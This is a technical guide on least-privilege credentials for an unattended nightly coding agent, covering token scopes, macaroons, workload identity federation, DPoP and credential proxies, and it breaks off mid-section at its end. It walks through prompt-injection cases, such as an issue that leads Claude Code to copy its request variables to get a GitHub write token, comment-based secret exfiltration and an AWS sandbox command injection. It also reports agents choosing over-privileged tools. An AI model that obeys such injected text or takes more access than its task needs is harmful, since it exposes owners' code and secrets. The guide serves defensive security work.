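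Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. Limiting a token in only one way often isn't enough. A read-only token that can access every repository still exposes all of the team's private code, and a token limited to one repository can do lasting harm if it can publish that project's releases. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends combining narrow permissions with temporary credentials, and tightening the permissions further when an agent handles sensitive data.

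The nightly job's Claude token can already be used only for model requests, so the main limit left to set is how much usage the team will pay for. Deciding how to limit the GitHub token takes more thought.

### GitHub's three kinds of token

A classic personal access token is the broadest kind. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it works on every repository its owner can access in their organizations and on all their personal repositories. Its permissions are also coarse. *Classic token* explains that one repository tool needs write access if the user gives it a classic token, because of a limitation in how these tokens define permissions. It also warns that another maintainer of the project could use the stored token to impersonate its owner.

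GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, which let the owner choose which repositories a token can access, even just one, and set each permission separately. Demir and colleagues found a leaked GitHub token that gave access to 3,496 repositories. A fine-grained token limited to one repository would have exposed only that repository.

*Classic token* lists the option of no expiry date as the only benefit of classic tokens. GitHub now also allows fine-grained tokens without an expiry date, unless an organization's policy forbids it. The remaining practical reasons to use a classic token are that a few API functions accept nothing else and that outside collaborators need one to reach an organization's repositories.

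An installation access token belongs to a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity that an account or organization installs on chosen repositories. GitHub issues these tokens on request, and each expires after an hour. The request can limit the token to particular repositories and permissions, and GitHub never grants more than the app itself has. If the request lists no permissions, the token gets all of the app's, so a script that omits the list still works, but its token may have permissions it doesn't need.

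A GitHub App takes more effort than a fine-grained personal access token because the team has to register it, install it, and protect the private key it uses to request tokens. That key is also a long-lived secret, so it should stay outside the agent's container. GitHub still suggests an app for automation, and it limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens.

### Permissions for the nightly job

The unofficial reference *GitHub · Authentication* lists 36 repository permissions for fine-grained tokens. The nightly job needs four of them, on one repository.

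| Permission | Setting | What the job uses it for | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Read | Basic access to the repository | Little of value to a thief |
| Issues | Read | Reading new bug reports | Reading every older issue |
| Contents | Read and write | Downloading code and uploading a branch | Changing other branches, merging pull requests, publishing releases |
| Pull requests | Read and write | Opening the pull request | Editing or closing other people's pull requests |

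Contents is the most dangerous of the four, because GitHub uses the same permission for uploading a draft and for publishing a release. The team can add a rule to the main branch that requires a developer's approval, so the token can't be used to merge unapproved work, but it can still be used to publish a release. If the project automatically publishes a package with each release, the team should require manual approval for that step too.

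The team should leave out the Workflows permission, so that GitHub rejects any upload that changes the project's CI files. A thief who could edit those files could make the CI runner reveal its secrets. Without this permission, a developer has to make the change by hand when an update affects a CI file. The team should also leave out Administration, which covers the repository's settings and access rules, because a thief could use it to remove the rule on the main branch.

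### Why a scope does not describe a task

Even limited to these four permissions, the token allows far more than one night's work requires. GitHub can check whether the token has permission to upload code, but not whether the code fixes the bug a user reported.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows how a system can lose the limits on a task even when each part works correctly. For example, a user lets an agent send an approved summary to Alice. The system records the permitted recipient and content, then issues a credential whose only scope is sending mail. The mail service correctly accepts that credential, but would also accept it for a confidential file addressed to Bob. The system has to include the original limits in the service's checks or enforce them before the request reaches the service.

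*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, similarly distinguishes permission to transfer money from permission to transfer $100 to Bob. In PAuth, submitting a task authorizes only the specific operations it implies. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which also describes PAuth, argues that finer scopes aren't enough, because no scope can express that a value in one request must come from another service's reply. On a benchmark with five suites of tasks, PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every malicious call.

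That is a strong result, but it may not carry over to vague tasks. "Transfer $100 to Bob" specifies the amount and the recipient, but "Fix the bugs that users reported overnight" doesn't specify which files the agent should edit, so an authorization system would have to allow a wide range of edits or refuse some useful ones.

The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. The first processes approved records locally, and the second sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first does the job with less access. In the nightly job, the agent needs a token to search GitHub for related issues, but not to work from a file of downloaded issues.

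Agents can't be relied on to choose tools with only the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Computing the smallest set of permissions

A program can work out the permissions instead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built one called MiniScope, which uses services' published lists of the API methods each OAuth scope allows. MiniScope ranks one scope as broader than another if it allows everything the other does and more.

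In MiniScope, the agent first submits a plan of the API calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks for the set of scopes that covers every call with the smallest total, adding up the methods each scope allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope therefore chooses all the scopes together using integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. It asks the user to approve any permission that the agent doesn't already have, and blocks calls outside the approved set.

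The researchers tested MiniScope on requests written by a language model for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. The excess was often small. GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more methods than necessary on average, depending on the type of request, while the worst open model allowed more than twice as many as necessary on average.

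The researchers also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 methods when 5 would have been enough. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only functions but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector was also described as read-only, but included an optional scope for changing and deleting files.

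MiniScope measures a scope's risk by counting the methods it allows, which is crude. Google has one scope for reading public calendar events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope treats the two as equivalent because they allow the same methods, though most people would care a great deal which one an agent had. MiniScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a scope the user has granted, for example by sending the wrong email.

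A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones, at least two sets were sufficient and could not be reduced further, and neither contained the other. For example, either of two Google scopes lets a program read information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the team is more worried about damage or disclosure.

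Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often working agents face such a choice. Still, the results show that a program's answer can depend on what its designer chose to count. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient permission sets. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a set with no unnecessary permissions, a much better result than that of the agents in the 544 scenarios. The tasks differ, but one likely reason is that Xu's models were given the options and only had to choose. Even so, in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one picked on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

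MiniScope's main drawback in use is its approval prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. An unattended job has no one to ask for approval, so the nightly team would have to calculate the permissions this way during the day and fix them in the token. If the agent needed any other permission at night, the work that depended on it would fail.

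### Tokens that only get narrower

The nightly job's permissions could also shrink as the work passes from one program to the next. If the agent starts a second agent to update the documentation and passes on its own token, the second agent gets all of the first one's permissions. With ordinary OAuth, the first agent can't make a weaker copy of its token, because only the authorization server can narrow a token, as *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out.

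OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program present one token to the server and receive a narrower one. IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, objects that every handover requires a call to the server, so no agent can delegate work while the server is down. The dependence on the server is a minor inconvenience for a job with one or two handovers a night.

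Macaroons, which avoid the call, are bearer tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that nobody can later remove. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), caveats can restrict the holder's authority but never expand it.

The mechanism relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The service creates the first code from its own secret key. Each new caveat uses the previous code as its key:

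code 0 = HMAC(service's secret key, token's identifier)

code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "this repository only")

code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "read only")

The first agent passes the identifier, both caveats and code 2 to the second agent. The service recomputes the chain from its secret key and accepts the token only if the result matches code 2. To remove "read only", the second agent would need code 1, which it can't compute from code 2.

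The service needs its secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can create new ones. Macaroons therefore suit a single organization in which every program that checks them is trusted, as *AIP* notes. A narrowed macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its limits. Narrowing doesn't help if the broader original is in the same container, because the thief can take that instead.

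CAPMAS (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adds a way to choose the first set of permissions. According to Zhou and Zhang, it picks scopes whose meaning matches the task, then issues macaroons that agents can narrow as they delegate. The cryptography guarantees that no later agent gets more permissions than an earlier one had, but choosing the initial scopes may depend on a language model's judgment. If those scopes are too broad, later agents can inherit the excess permissions.

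In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 handovers from one agent to another in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, assuming that an attacker completely controlled the second agent. The attacker could take all 8,100 actions with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 when tokens were narrowed to the delegated task. Checking a token took about 2.6 microseconds, which is too little delay to be a reason against narrowing.

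The setup largely explains the size of the difference, because the shared token allowed everything by design and each delegated task was tiny. A real GitHub token's permissions fall somewhere between these extremes. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Still, the experiment supports the general point that the damage from a narrowed token depends on the size of the task and doesn't grow as the company adds more systems.

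Tokens can carry a budget in the same way. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the example of a user who lets a travel agent program spend up to $5,000. The program then gives a flight-booking agent a limit of $1,500. Each service can check that no limit in the chain exceeds the one before it.

Checking each agent's limit separately doesn't limit the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys one item, staying within its own limit, so the user ends up with two. The same can happen when one agent repeats a request that timed out but had succeeded. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the budget before spending it. Giving each night's branch a fixed name would similarly help in the nightly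 job, because a repeated upload would update the existing pull request instead of opening another.

Revoking a token is also harder when services can check it without contacting anyone, because a service may never learn that the user has canceled it. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that an online check is usually worth the delay. Requiring that check removes some of the independence that made these tokens attractive, but agents can still narrow a token's permissions without help.

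None of this is an established standard for agents yet. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) is another draft. The nightly team can get much of the benefit today from GitHub's installation tokens. A script outside the container can request a read-only token for issues and code and another token with write access, then give each to the step that needs it.

### Separating reading from writing

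Under the Agents Rule of Two, no single step should combine untrusted input, secrets and changes to outside systems. The team can mostly achieve this by splitting the nightly job into two scripts, one that runs before the agent and one that runs after it. The first script needs only a read-only GitHub token. The agent saves its changes as a patch, a file that lists the edited lines. The second script has a write token, which it uses to apply the patch to a new branch and open one pull request.

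The second script is the same every night, and no language model decides what it does. A stranger's issue may influence the patch, but it can't make the script delete a branch or publish a release. The script can also enforce limits that GitHub's scopes can't, such as rejecting any patch that touches CI files or exceeds 500 lines, and opening at most one pull request a night.

GitHub offers this arrangement in its Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A developer describes the task in a Markdown file. By default the agent runs with read-only permissions, so it can't open a pull request or post a comment itself. Instead it produces a structured request, which GitHub calls a safe output, and a separate job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. The developer lists the kinds of output allowed and can cap the number of each.

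Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" attack shows the limits of such a list. If a workflow allows comments, an injected agent can still use the writing job to post one that contains a secret. The separation protects a secret only if the agent never had it. In the nightly job the agent still holds the model credential, so on a strict reading its step does not meet the Rule of Two.

Even when split into separate steps, the workflow still turns strangers' text into code changes. Those steps would have passed along the malicious documentation change that Microsoft observed, so a developer still has to review each pull request, which is easier when the patch is small.

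This design makes the agent less flexible. It can't ask a user for more details unless the team has allowed comments, and it can't see whether GitHub's tests passed and try again. The team also has to change the writing script for every new kind of action. These limits matter little for a job that does much the same thing every night, but they would matter much more for an agent that developers use for varied work during the day.

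### The agent's own identity or a person's

A token also determines whose name appears on the agent's work. An agent using a personal access token acts as the developer who created the token, while an agent using a GitHub App acts under the app's name.

Letting an agent use a developer's account is easy. The developer can create the token in a few minutes, and the company doesn't have to administer another account. The agent can't do more than the developer's existing GitHub permissions allow, and a named person is clearly responsible for it.

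Security is another argument for borrowing. If an agent has broad access of its own and many people can give it instructions, one of them may get it to do something that their own account doesn't allow. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) discuss this as the confused deputy problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. An agent that always acts with the requester's permissions avoids it. This argument is strongest for an assistant that serves a whole company and much weaker for the nightly job, which runs on a schedule and has no single requester.

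If an agent uses a developer's token, any malicious change it makes appears in the records as that developer's work. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* describes pasting a user's OAuth token into an agent as a form of impersonation that degrades the audit trail. The agent may also inherit access that the developer has accumulated over years. A fine-grained token can narrow that access, but the records will still show the developer's name.

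When an agent has its own identity, its actions are easy to find in the logs, and the team can cut off its access without locking anyone out. The job also keeps working when a developer leaves. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data beyond what anyone intended. Microsoft sells identity-management services, but the warning fits the cases of leaked tokens that had far more access than their jobs needed.

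However, somebody has to manage the new identity by reviewing its permissions, protecting its key and removing it when the job ends. A company with hundreds of agents could easily lose track of some, and a forgotten app keeps its access even after everyone who knew about it has left.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If the nightly job uses a developer's token, that developer counts as the author, so a colleague has to approve the change. With an app's token, the app is the author, and the developer who wrote the agent's prompt can approve the result alone. This is convenient for a team of one or two, but a team that relies on two people seeing every change should require a second reviewer for the app's pull requests.

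A separate identity also doesn't show which person was behind an action. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, argue that people should be able to trace each important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterward. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. An app's name in the log only partly meets the first requirement. The team that runs the nightly job should also record who owns it and who last changed its prompt or schedule.

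Anthropic expects that the answer "may be a blend of the two." In its desktop agent Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. Each session gets its own token, which has fewer permissions and which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. GitHub Apps offer another kind of blend. When an app acts on behalf of a user, GitHub allows only what both have permission to do.

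Each vendor currently sets these limits in its own way, so a company that uses several agents has to manage several systems. Anthropic has called for common identity standards and refers readers to a project on AI agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards agency.

For the nightly job, a GitHub App is the better long-term choice because the work belongs to the team and will continue after any one member leaves. A fine-grained personal token limited to the one repository is an acceptable start if nobody has time to set up the app.

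## Replacing stored tokens with short-lived ones

Even with narrow permissions, the nightly job's tokens are secrets that someone has to store, replace and remember to revoke. Workload identity federation removes the need to store such a token. The platform that starts the job signs a statement identifying it, called a workload identity. The job presents this statement to a service and receives a token that expires within minutes or hours.

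Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available for its API on June 17, 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* describes an equivalent for its own API.

Suppose the nightly team moves its job from the rented machine to GitHub Actions, which can issue such statements. The built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which expires when the job ends, can replace the stored GitHub token, and federation can replace the stored Claude token.

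### How the exchange works

According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator first creates three records in Anthropic's console. The issuer record names the party whose signatures Anthropic will trust, in this case GitHub. The service account gives the job an identity at Anthropic but has no password or login. The federation rule connects the two, lists the conditions a statement must meet, and sets the scope and lifetime of the token that Anthropic will issue.

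Each night, the exchange then goes like this:

1. The workflow file gives the job a permission named `id-token: write`, without which GitHub issues no statement.
2. GitHub places a web address and a temporary request token in the job's environment variables.
3. The job sends the request token to that address and specifies the statement's audience, meaning the service that will receive it. GitHub returns a signed statement that expires after about five minutes.
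4. The job sends the statement to Anthropic with the ID of the federation rule it wants to use.
5. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, then checks the issuer, the audience, the expiry time and the rule's other conditions.
6. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token, which Claude Code sends with its model requests.

The statement is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for signed data, and follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), an identity standard built on OAuth. A public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so GitHub and Anthropic don't need to share a secret.

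Anthropic also limits how long the token can outlive the statement:

token lifetime = the smaller of (the rule's lifetime) and (2 × the statement's remaining life)

The token always lasts at least 60 seconds. A rule can allow up to 24 hours, but a GitHub statement has at most about five minutes left before it expires, so the nightly job's token lasts at most about ten minutes. If the job waited four minutes before the exchange, the token would last only two minutes.

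### The statement and the rule that accepts it

A statement contains fields called claims. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than 20, but the nightly job needs only a few. The table shows plausible values and a strict rule for accepting them.

| Claim | Value for the nightly job | What Anthropic should require |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | GitHub Actions' address | An exact match |
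| `aud` (audience) | The Claude API's address | An exact match |
| `sub` (subject) | `repo:example-team@1234/app@5678:ref:refs/heads/main` | An exact match |
| `workflow_ref` | The path of the nightly workflow file on the main branch | An exact match |
| `event_name` | `schedule` | An exact match |
| `exp` (expiry) | About five minutes after GitHub signed it | A time in the future |
| `jti` (unique ID) | A different value in each statement | A value not exchanged before |

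GitHub signs statements under the same issuer for every repository that uses Actions. A valid signature therefore proves only that some GitHub job requested the statement, so the rule's conditions have to identify which one. According to the *WIF reference*, Anthropic rejects a rule that checks only the audience, because it would accept every statement from the issuer.

The sample rule in Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* accepts any workflow on one repository's main branch. Adding conditions for the workflow file and the event, as in the table, keeps the repository's other workflows from getting a model token. The team should add the event condition last, because Anthropic's setup wizard waits only 15 minutes for a test exchange. The team therefore has to start the job by hand, and GitHub would report a different event from the one the condition requires.

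Authentication can also fail if the team assigns the job to a GitHub environment (a named deployment target with its own approval rules). The environment's name then replaces the branch in the subject, so a rule written to match the exact branch-based subject no longer does. The job receives only the message "Authentication failed", because a more specific error would help an outsider work out the matching rule. An administrator can usually find the reason in the console's authentication history.

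The numbers in the subject are permanent IDs for the owner and the repository, which GitHub now adds to protect against reused names (GitHub, 2026). The older format contained only names, so if a team gave up its account name, a stranger could register it and get statements that the team's old rules still accepted. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 use the new format automatically.

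GitHub originally joined each name to its ID with a hyphen, which names can also contain, so a stranger could have chosen names that exactly reproduced another project's subject. According to BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats*, GitHub made such a match impossible by switching to the @ sign. If the nightly team's repository is older, the team should opt in to the new format and update its rule at the same time.

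A short-lived token can still have broad permissions. By default, Anthropic gives a federated token the same access as a workspace API key, including access to stored files. A narrower scope, `workspace:inference`, allows little beyond model requests and is the better choice for the nightly job. Darktrace's researchers uploaded stolen data to Anthropic's file storage in their demonstration, which a thief could not do with the narrower token.

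Federation also makes the workflow file more sensitive. Anyone who can change that file on the main branch can make the job request a token and send it elsewhere, so the team should require a second person to approve those changes. The branch condition keeps the same edit from working on any other branch.

### The token-exchange standard

RFC 8693 defines OAuth's token exchange, which can narrow a token and also record who is acting for whom. A program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party it is acting for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program itself. The server checks them and returns a new token, which can identify both parties. If an assistant files an expense report for an employee, for example, the finance system can identify both the employee and the assistant.

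The nightly job doesn't act for a particular person, so it doesn't need the second identity. Anthropic's exchange uses a simpler standard, RFC 7523, in which a program trades a signed statement for an access token.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) combines the two standards for companies whose employees sign in to many services through one identity provider. An application uses token exchange to get a signed assertion from that provider, then redeems the assertion for an access token at another service. This lets the company decide centrally which applications may reach which services. The draft is better suited to an assistant that works for a signed-in employee than to a job that runs at night.

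### Write access without a stored GitHub secret

*Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), by RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security, describes a case in which an attacker could have taken over a repository even though the agent's job stored no long-lived GitHub secret. The flaw was in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which gets its GitHub access through the kind of exchange described above. The job requests a statement from GitHub and sends it to Anthropic, which returns an installation token for its Claude GitHub App. The app can change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

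The job's environment variables contained the address and request token for getting a statement. Anyone who read them while the job was running could request a statement, send it to Anthropic and receive the same write token. The default workflow file listed only read permissions for code, issues and pull requests, plus `id-token: write`. This last permission does not itself grant write access to anything else, as GitHub notes, so a developer who reviewed the file could reasonably have concluded that the job was read-only.

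An outsider first had to get text to the agent. The action was supposed to run only for people with write access to the repository, but its check accepted every GitHub App, and anyone can create one. One of the action's two modes had no other safeguard, so a stranger's issue could lead Claude to read the environment variables and copy them into the issue. The repository that holds the action's own code ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed that code and reached every project that used the action.

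RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed the check four days later. On January 17 he reported a second problem. Any user could trigger Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, and the action published a public summary of its work. An attacker could use that summary to get a token with permission to edit issues, then use the token to change a trusted user's issue before another workflow read it. The attacker could then reach the same request variables.

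Anthropic turned the summary off by default, made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow started, and began removing secrets from the environment of the processes Claude Code starts. It also restricted the arguments Claude could pass to GitHub's command-line program. The fixes took several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK found ways around earlier ones, and are included in version 1.0.94 of the action. On February 17, before the work was finished, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline.

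These changes make it harder for a stranger to reach the agent or get secrets out, but RyotaK describes no change to the exchange itself. Anything that can read the request variables may still be able to get a write token if the Claude app is installed on the repository. The nightly team should leave the app uninstalled, because its publishing script can use the built-in token instead.

### Temporary credentials in an AWS sandbox

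Cloud platforms also supply temporary credentials to the machines they run. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, the Code Interpreter gives an agent an isolated virtual machine for running code. A customer can attach a role, an identity with a set of AWS permissions, and AWS then makes temporary credentials for that role available at a local address inside the machine. Any code running there can read them, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*.

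In September 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) described a way to get those credentials using outside text. BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia had found that AWS's helper function for installing Python packages didn't check package names properly, so a crafted name could run commands in the sandbox, including ones that read the role's credentials.

AWS fixed the check in version 1.6.1 of its software kit in April, but Garcia got around the fix. Version 1.18.1, released in July, treats the whole name as text. For customers who can't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing the function any untrusted or model-generated input. For the earlier flaw, AWS had recommended a fixed list of approved packages.

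The final fix stops a package's name from running as a command, but a malicious package that installs normally can still read the credentials. BeyondTrust therefore recommends not attaching a role to a Code Interpreter that doesn't need to use AWS, since the machine then has no credentials to steal. Two other parts of AgentCore require a role, so customers have to limit that role's permissions instead.

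A theft from AgentCore could also be hard to detect afterward. By default, AWS's audit log records when someone creates one of these sandboxes but not when someone runs a command in it. Customers can turn on logging for command runs, but they need a separate log to see the commands themselves.

### What an expiry time does not limit

Expiry limits what a thief can do after the run. A federated token copied from the nightly job stops working within about ten minutes, so a copy in an old log, transcript or container image is useless by the time anyone is likely to find it. This is a substantial benefit because many owners leave leaked secrets valid for years.

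Expiry gives much less protection against an attacker who acts during the run. Changing a repository takes seconds, so even a ten-minute token lasts long enough for an attacker to do so. The GitHub tokens exposed by the Codex flaw that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported were also short-lived.

An attacker who can request new tokens can also keep access for longer than ten minutes. Each GitHub statement lasts only five minutes, but the address for requesting them works for the whole job. During a three-hour job, someone who copied the request variables at the start could keep getting new model tokens until the job ended, and the last would work for up to ten minutes afterward. Anthropic's rule against exchanging a statement twice wouldn't prevent this, because each new statement has its own ID.

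The request variables may also give access to services other than the model, because whoever uses them chooses the audience and can request a statement for any service. If the team's cloud account accepts every workflow in the repository, a thief inside the nightly job could get cloud credentials that the job never uses. Each service should accept only the workflow that needs it. For example, the cloud account could accept only jobs in the team's deployment environment, and the team could require a reviewer to approve each of those jobs.

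Short-lived credentials can also be harder to cancel. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, each agent belongs to one Slack channel and proves its identity to outside systems with a signed statement. Anthropic says the statement lasts ten minutes and nobody can revoke it sooner. This matters little, because few teams could detect a theft and respond within ten minutes, but it would matter much more for a token that lasts a day.

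### Tokens that need a private key

A federated token from Anthropic is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it from any computer until it expires. A sender-constrained token works only if the sender proves that it holds the matching private key. OAuth has two common ways to provide this proof.

With DPoP (RFC 9449), the program creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer ties the access token to a fingerprint of the public key. For each request, the program signs a proof that contains the request's method, address and time. The service checks that the proof was signed with the private key that matches the fingerprint, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

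With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the program proves it holds the private key for its certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. The token works only over connections that use that certificate. Every program needs a certificate, which is easier to arrange in a company that already issues and renews them automatically.

Both methods stop a thief from using the token elsewhere, unless the thief also gets the key. If the nightly job kept its private key in a file beside the token, a malicious package could take both. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this limit with a program that issues tokens tied to an agent's identity. The program blocked a stolen token presented from elsewhere, but accepted it when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

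Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, because the chip signs data without releasing the key. But code inside the sandbox may still be able to request a signature or prompt the agent to make the request. The service would then receive a valid token and a valid proof from the correct machine. Sender constraints would therefore not have stopped the malicious documentation change that Microsoft observed.

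Few agents use these protections so far. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of four tools for building or connecting agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to tie a token to its holder. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, offered partial protection by limiting each token to one server.

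### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a way to give agents hardware-held keys without letting them use those keys freely. The design is based on the passkey, a login method in which a person's device holds a separate key for each website. The browser determines which site is asking, so a fake site can't get a login for the real one. Passkeys need a person to approve each use, so they don't suit an agent running alone.

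In Ganesan's design, an authenticator program outside the agent's sandbox creates a hardware-held key for each service. A person signs a mandate with their own passkey, listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when that permission ends. When the agent needs to log in to a service, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a request. The service then returns a short-lived token tied to the agent's key through DPoP.

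The authenticator takes the destination from the live network connection rather than from the model. If hidden instructions sent the agent to an attacker's website, the authenticator would have no key for that site, and a signature made for GitHub would not work there. For high-risk actions such as publishing a package, the authenticator also sends an approval request to a person's phone, and the approval covers only that action.

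Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the three, malicious versions of a software tool called Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. With hardware keys, the machines would have had no credentials on disk to steal. These are judgments about a design that nobody has fully built or measured in use.

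Ganesan acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence could still misuse any service the mandate allows. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched, so that malicious programs can't get signatures. But a package that the nightly agent installs would run as a descendant of one of those processes, so the check might not exclude it. Ganesan also notes that most desktop operating systems can't reliably identify which process requested a signature.

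The phone approvals would work well for releases. The nightly job has no reason to publish one, so a request at 2 a.m. would suggest an attack, and it would stay pending until someone woke up. The approvals would protect less well against frequent actions, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

### Services and machines without federation

Many services that agents use accept only stored keys. Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to services. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The proportions may have changed since then.

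For such a service, the job can instead use federation to fetch the key from a vault. GitHub's documentation includes settings for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used product that can accept a job's statement and return a stored key. The job then needs no permanent password for the vault, and the vault can log which job fetched the key, but the key is as long-lived as before.

Federation also needs a platform that can confirm the job's identity. Anthropic accepts statements from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Kubernetes (a system for running containers) and others. If the nightly team rents its machine from a small hosting company with no such service, the team would have to move the job or sign its own statements. Signing them would require a private key, which is another long-lived secret to protect.

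Claude Code does not read federation settings in bare mode or in Anthropic's cloud sessions. Elsewhere, it uses the one-year token ahead of federated credentials, so a team could set up federation and see the job succeed every night without realizing that it was still using the old token. The `/status` command shows which source is in use. After the switch, the team should remove the old credential from the job and revoke it, because a forgotten copy would still work.

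The cost may change too, because Anthropic bills federated requests to an API workspace instead of a subscription. A small team would have to decide whether the shorter exposure is worth API prices.

### Runs that outlast the token

If the nightly job takes three hours, a ten-minute token expires before the job finishes. Anthropic's software starts to renew a token two minutes before it expires, so the job would need about 23 exchanges. If an exchange fails, the software keeps using the old token until 30 seconds before expiry and then reports an error. An outage of about 90 seconds that starts when a renewal is due could therefore interrupt a job that would have kept running with a one-year token.

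Each renewal also needs a new statement, because GitHub's statements expire after five minutes and Anthropic accepts each one only once. Anthropic's software reads the statement from a file, so if the job writes that file only at the start, its first renewal fails.

Anthropic suggests a background loop that fetches a new statement periodically. If the loop runs every minute, the statement has about four minutes left when the software reads it, and the new token lasts about eight minutes. An administrator can also turn off the single-use check, but Anthropic describes this as a last resort because it removes protection against replayed statements for every rule that uses the same issuer.

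Longer-lasting statements reduce the number of renewals. By default, Anthropic accepts statements that last up to an hour, and such a statement could produce a token that lasts up to two hours if the rule allows it. A three-hour job would then need only one or two renewals, but a thief could also use a stolen token for up to two hours.

GitHub access is simpler if the team splits the job into two scripts. Each script can get its own token when it starts, so no GitHub token has to stay valid while the agent works between them.

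The renewal loop needs GitHub's request variables for the whole run, and in RyotaK's case those variables gave an attacker write access. The team can run the loop directly on the CI runner and put the agent in a container that receives only the statement file. An attacker in the container could then steal a statement or a model token, but could not ask GitHub for a statement addressed to another service. The container also must not have access to the runner's other processes or to Docker's control socket, since either could expose the request variables.

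## Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

Even a ten-minute token is useful to a thief who can copy it. A credential-injecting proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real credential to the agent's requests as they leave. The agent holds only a placeholder, so a malicious package that searches the container does not find the real credential. This method also works with the many services that accept only static keys.

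In its deployment guidance, Anthropic recommends keeping the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy hides the credential from the agent and gives a team one place to store secrets and to restrict and log requests. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, has such a proxy built in.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the nightly team moves its job into a Docker sandbox. A developer first stores an Anthropic API key on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. Each model request then takes this route:

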